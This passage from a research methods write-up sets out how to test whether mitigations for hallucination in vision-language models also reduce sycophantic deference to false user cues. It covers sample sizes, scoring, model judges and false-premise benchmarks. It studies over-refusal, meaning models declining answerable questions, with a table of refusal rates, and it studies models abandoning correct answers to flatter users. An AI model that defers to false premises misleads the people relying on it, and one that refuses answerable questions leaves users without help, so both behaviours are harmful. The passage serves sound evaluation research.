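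Questions about the same image are not independent. If six questions share an image, as in POPE, and their values of d have a correlation of 0.1, the number of questions required rises by half, to 3,000 on 500 images. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark but raised it by only a tenth on another. Different phrasings of the same cue are not independent either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

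A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the gains are equal, because the test may have been too small. The laboratory should decide beforehand how large a difference it would treat as negligible, as the same paper does with its equivalence bounds. Showing that two truly equal gains differ by less than 3 points takes about 2,200 items. The paper also compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The laboratory could do the same by running the model twice without any mitigation, which should give a D of about zero.

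Testing six mitigations under four misleading conditions gives 24 comparisons. Even if no method affected the gap, one or two would probably reach the 5 per cent significance level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, corrects for the full number of tests, not just those a researcher chooses to report.

### Scoring the answers

Many studies of sycophancy count only the correct answers that a model abandons. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) also counts the wrong answers that the model corrects, and reports that the trade-off between abandoning correct answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much the model may write before answering. The limit on reply length should therefore be the same with and without the mitigation, unless longer replies are part of the mitigation.

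Both rates are useful, but neither should replace D, because a mitigation changes the set of answers they are calculated from. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 neutral questions correctly but gets 300 of those 800 wrong when a false cue is added, a rate of 37.5 per cent. A mitigation then corrects 60 more neutral answers, but the model still gets 45 of those 60 wrong with the cue. The rate rises to 345 of 860, or 40.1 per cent. By this measure the model is more deferential, although it now answers 15 more questions correctly with the false cue than before.

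A regression on individual answers can help explain the changes. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) took text-only answers that were right when the user had stated a belief, and modelled whether they stayed right after the model was instructed not to be sycophantic. The predictors included whether the user's belief was correct and whether the right answer was positive or negative. Applied to a hallucination mitigation, the same analysis would show whether the model keeps its correct answers when the user is right.

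Randomness in the answers also adds noise to the scores. For short answers, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct answer as the score, which removes sampling noise. For longer replies, he recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Dang and colleagues found that the share of a model's most common answer settled after 5 to 15 repeats. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the model under test. Greedy decoding still belongs in this experiment as a separate baseline, because without it a decoding method could get credit for gains that come only from a cut-off that makes sampling less random.

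#### Model judges

Open-ended replies need a judge, and how reliably a model judges them depends on what it has to decide. GPT-4o was reliable on MAD-Bench, where it only had to detect whether a reply disputed the premise. In *The Mirage of Multimodality*, Ji, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the more truthful of two answers about deceptive images. GPT-4o matched the human choice only 57.0 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. A 7-billion-parameter model they trained for the task reached 88.4 per cent, but its training examples came from the same benchmark, so it may do worse elsewhere.

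Errors by the judge shrink the differences it measures. If a judge correctly labels 90 per cent of right answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones, a true difference of 3 points appears as 2.4, and the number of items needed rises from 2,000 to more than 3,100. Uneven errors are worse, because a judge that too often marks confident objections as correct would favour any method that produces more of them. People should therefore check the judge's verdicts on a sample of replies from every wording, with and without the mitigation, and hide from the judge which condition each reply came from.

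#### What the mitigation costs

A mitigation can reduce false claims simply by making the model say less. In Fazli and colleagues' results for LLaVA-NeXT, the hallucination rate in captions correlated positively (0.73) with the share of real objects the captions mentioned. The laboratory should therefore report that share for open descriptions and, for ordinary questions, how often replies give the requested detail.

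The evaluation should also include a general test of visual ability. Fazli and colleagues used MMStar, a benchmark that excludes questions a model can answer from text alone. Only 2 of their 18 combinations of model and method gained more than a point on MMStar's questions about fine detail. If a method raises D but lowers scores on a test like this, users may be worse off with it.

### Questions that still have an answer

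A false premise doesn't always make a question unanswerable. For example, someone might call a photograph of a dog on a bench a painting and ask what animal is on the bench. The useful reply corrects the mistake and says the animal is a dog. Refusing to answer would be over-rejection.

*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with more than 41,000 pairs of images and questions, includes both kinds of question. Some can't be answered because their premise is false, such as a question about the colour of a hat that a man isn't wearing. Others have a false or irrelevant premise but can still be answered from the image. The table shows scores out of 100 for open questions. Each score combines the share of proper refusals or correct answers with a judge's rating of the explanation. The last column shows the percentage of questions that each model refused when it received no image.

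| Model | Nothing to answer | Still answerable | Refused without an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.3 | 90.5 | 32 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.5 | 74.3 | 92 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 74.8 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0 | 21.8 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 61.5 | 4 |

Qwen3.5-27B did well on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model can refuse the unanswerable ones without doing worse on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 21.8 on answerable open questions but 88.3 on the yes-or-no version, and the reply format may explain this gap as much as the model's judgement does. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 6.5 is also hard to reconcile with its result on IMAVB, where it rejected 94 per cent of false visual premises when rejection was one of the options.

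Zhu and colleagues interpret a high refusal rate without images as a possible sign that the wording reveals which questions are unanswerable, or that the model is simply cautious, but refusing is the right response when there is no image. A better check would compare refusal rates for answerable and unanswerable questions, both without their images. If a model refuses more of the unanswerable ones, the wording must be helping it identify them.

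These items would need some adaptation. Removing the premise from an answerable question gives its neutral version, and replacing it with a true one gives the control. Many of the premises don't point to a particular wrong answer. For example, calling a photograph a painting by Picasso doesn't suggest what is in the middle of it, so such items test whether a model gets distracted more than whether it defers to the premise. The number of questions also matters. Nearly all the published refusal rates for yes-or-no questions are even whole percentages, which suggests about 50 questions per category despite the size of the benchmark.

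The judges agreed with people on 96.8 per cent of refusals but only 89.3 per cent of explanation ratings. Although refusals are easier to judge, a test should also score the explanation, because a model can correctly refuse the question about the hat by replying "I can't answer" without noticing that there is no hat.

Instructing Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse improved its performance on unanswerable questions but worsened it on answerable ones. Fine-tuning on these questions improved the refusals of three small models but lowered their MMStar scores by 3.7 to 5.2 points.

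### Cues of increasing strength

Testing at a single cue strength can make two different mitigations look alike. In the next table, which uses invented values, the cue lowers the correct answer's logit relative to the wrong answer's. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, and under greedy decoding the model answers correctly whenever it is positive.

| Method | No cue | Weak cue | Medium cue | Strong cue |
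|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Stronger visual evidence | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weaker response to cues | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both methods correct the answer when the cue is of medium strength, and neither changes the neutral answer, which was already right. Their results differ only under the strong cue. Strengthening the visual evidence raises every value in the row by the same amount, so a strong enough cue still overrides the evidence. Weakening the response to cues makes the values change less as the cue gets stronger.

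TruthfulVQA, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, has about 5,000 mostly deceptive images and three levels of questions. First-level questions are about plainly visible facts, such as the number of people. Second-level questions contain a subtly misleading suggestion, and third-level questions follow a series of factual-sounding claims. For example, one third-level question discusses the intelligence of horses before asking whether horses can now play the accordion. Across more than 50 models, mean accuracy was 81.9 per cent at the first level, 55.4 at the second and 45.0 at the third.

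These drops can't be attributed to stronger cues, because each level asks a different question about the image. The accordion question would be odd even without an introduction. To test transfer with these images, the laboratory would keep one question per image and vary only the material around it, from a tentative opinion to a firm claim supported by reasons.

The summary index that Ji and colleagues use also has a flaw, because it can improve when accuracy at the first level falls. The index adds the proportional drop in accuracy from the second level to the third to a weighted version of the drop from the first to the second, and lower values are supposed to mean more resistance. With equal weights, the mean accuracies give 0.51. If accuracy at the first level fell to 70 per cent and nothing else changed, the index would improve to 0.40.

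The misleading cues must be strong enough to lower accuracy. Rabby and colleagues found that strong disagreement changed many of the models' moral judgements, while a mild suggestion changed almost none, with a highest rate of 1.54 per cent (2 of 130 images). With so little accuracy lost, no mitigation could show any recovery. They tested strong disagreement on 1,264 images but the mild suggestion on only a subset, so the comparison would be firmer if both had used the same images.

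### Results that would favour each expectation

If better use of the image reduces errors on both neutral and misleading questions, methods with larger neutral gains should also have larger misleading gains, and D should be zero or above. The pattern should hold for presuppositions and captions as well as added opinions. It should be clearest on images where the object is hard to see, because more visual evidence can change the answer there. On the graded cues, the margins should rise by about the same amount at every cue strength.

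Separate deference predicts that, for methods tuned on neutral questions, D will be close to the negative of the neutral gain. It also predicts that a method acting only on the cue would raise accuracy on misleading questions without changing accuracy on neutral ones. Switching off the copying heads in the counting experiment came close to this, at least on POPE. On the graded cues, such a method should give about the same result at every cue level.

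A failure to transfer counts against the common remedy only if the neutral gain came from better use of the image. Visual contrastive decoding raised some POPE scores by making models answer "yes" more often, and neither view gives a reason to expect such a gain to survive a false cue. The laboratory should therefore check that each method makes the model better at both confirming present objects and denying absent ones. It should also run a sham method that adds a constant to the "yes" score. If the sham transfers as well as the real method, the result is not evidence about the model's use of the image.

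The test should also include a case in which success is certain, such as deleting the false cue by hand before the model receives the question. Accuracy on the misleading questions should then return to the neutral level, apart from chance variation. If it doesn't, the scoring or the pairing of items is faulty, and the other results can't be trusted.

The outcome may well depend on cue strength. A method that strengthens the visual evidence could have a D above zero when the cue is "It looks like there is one" and below zero when the cue is a confident claim backed by reasons. Each expectation would then hold over part of the range, and the useful finding would be the cue strength at which the protection stops.
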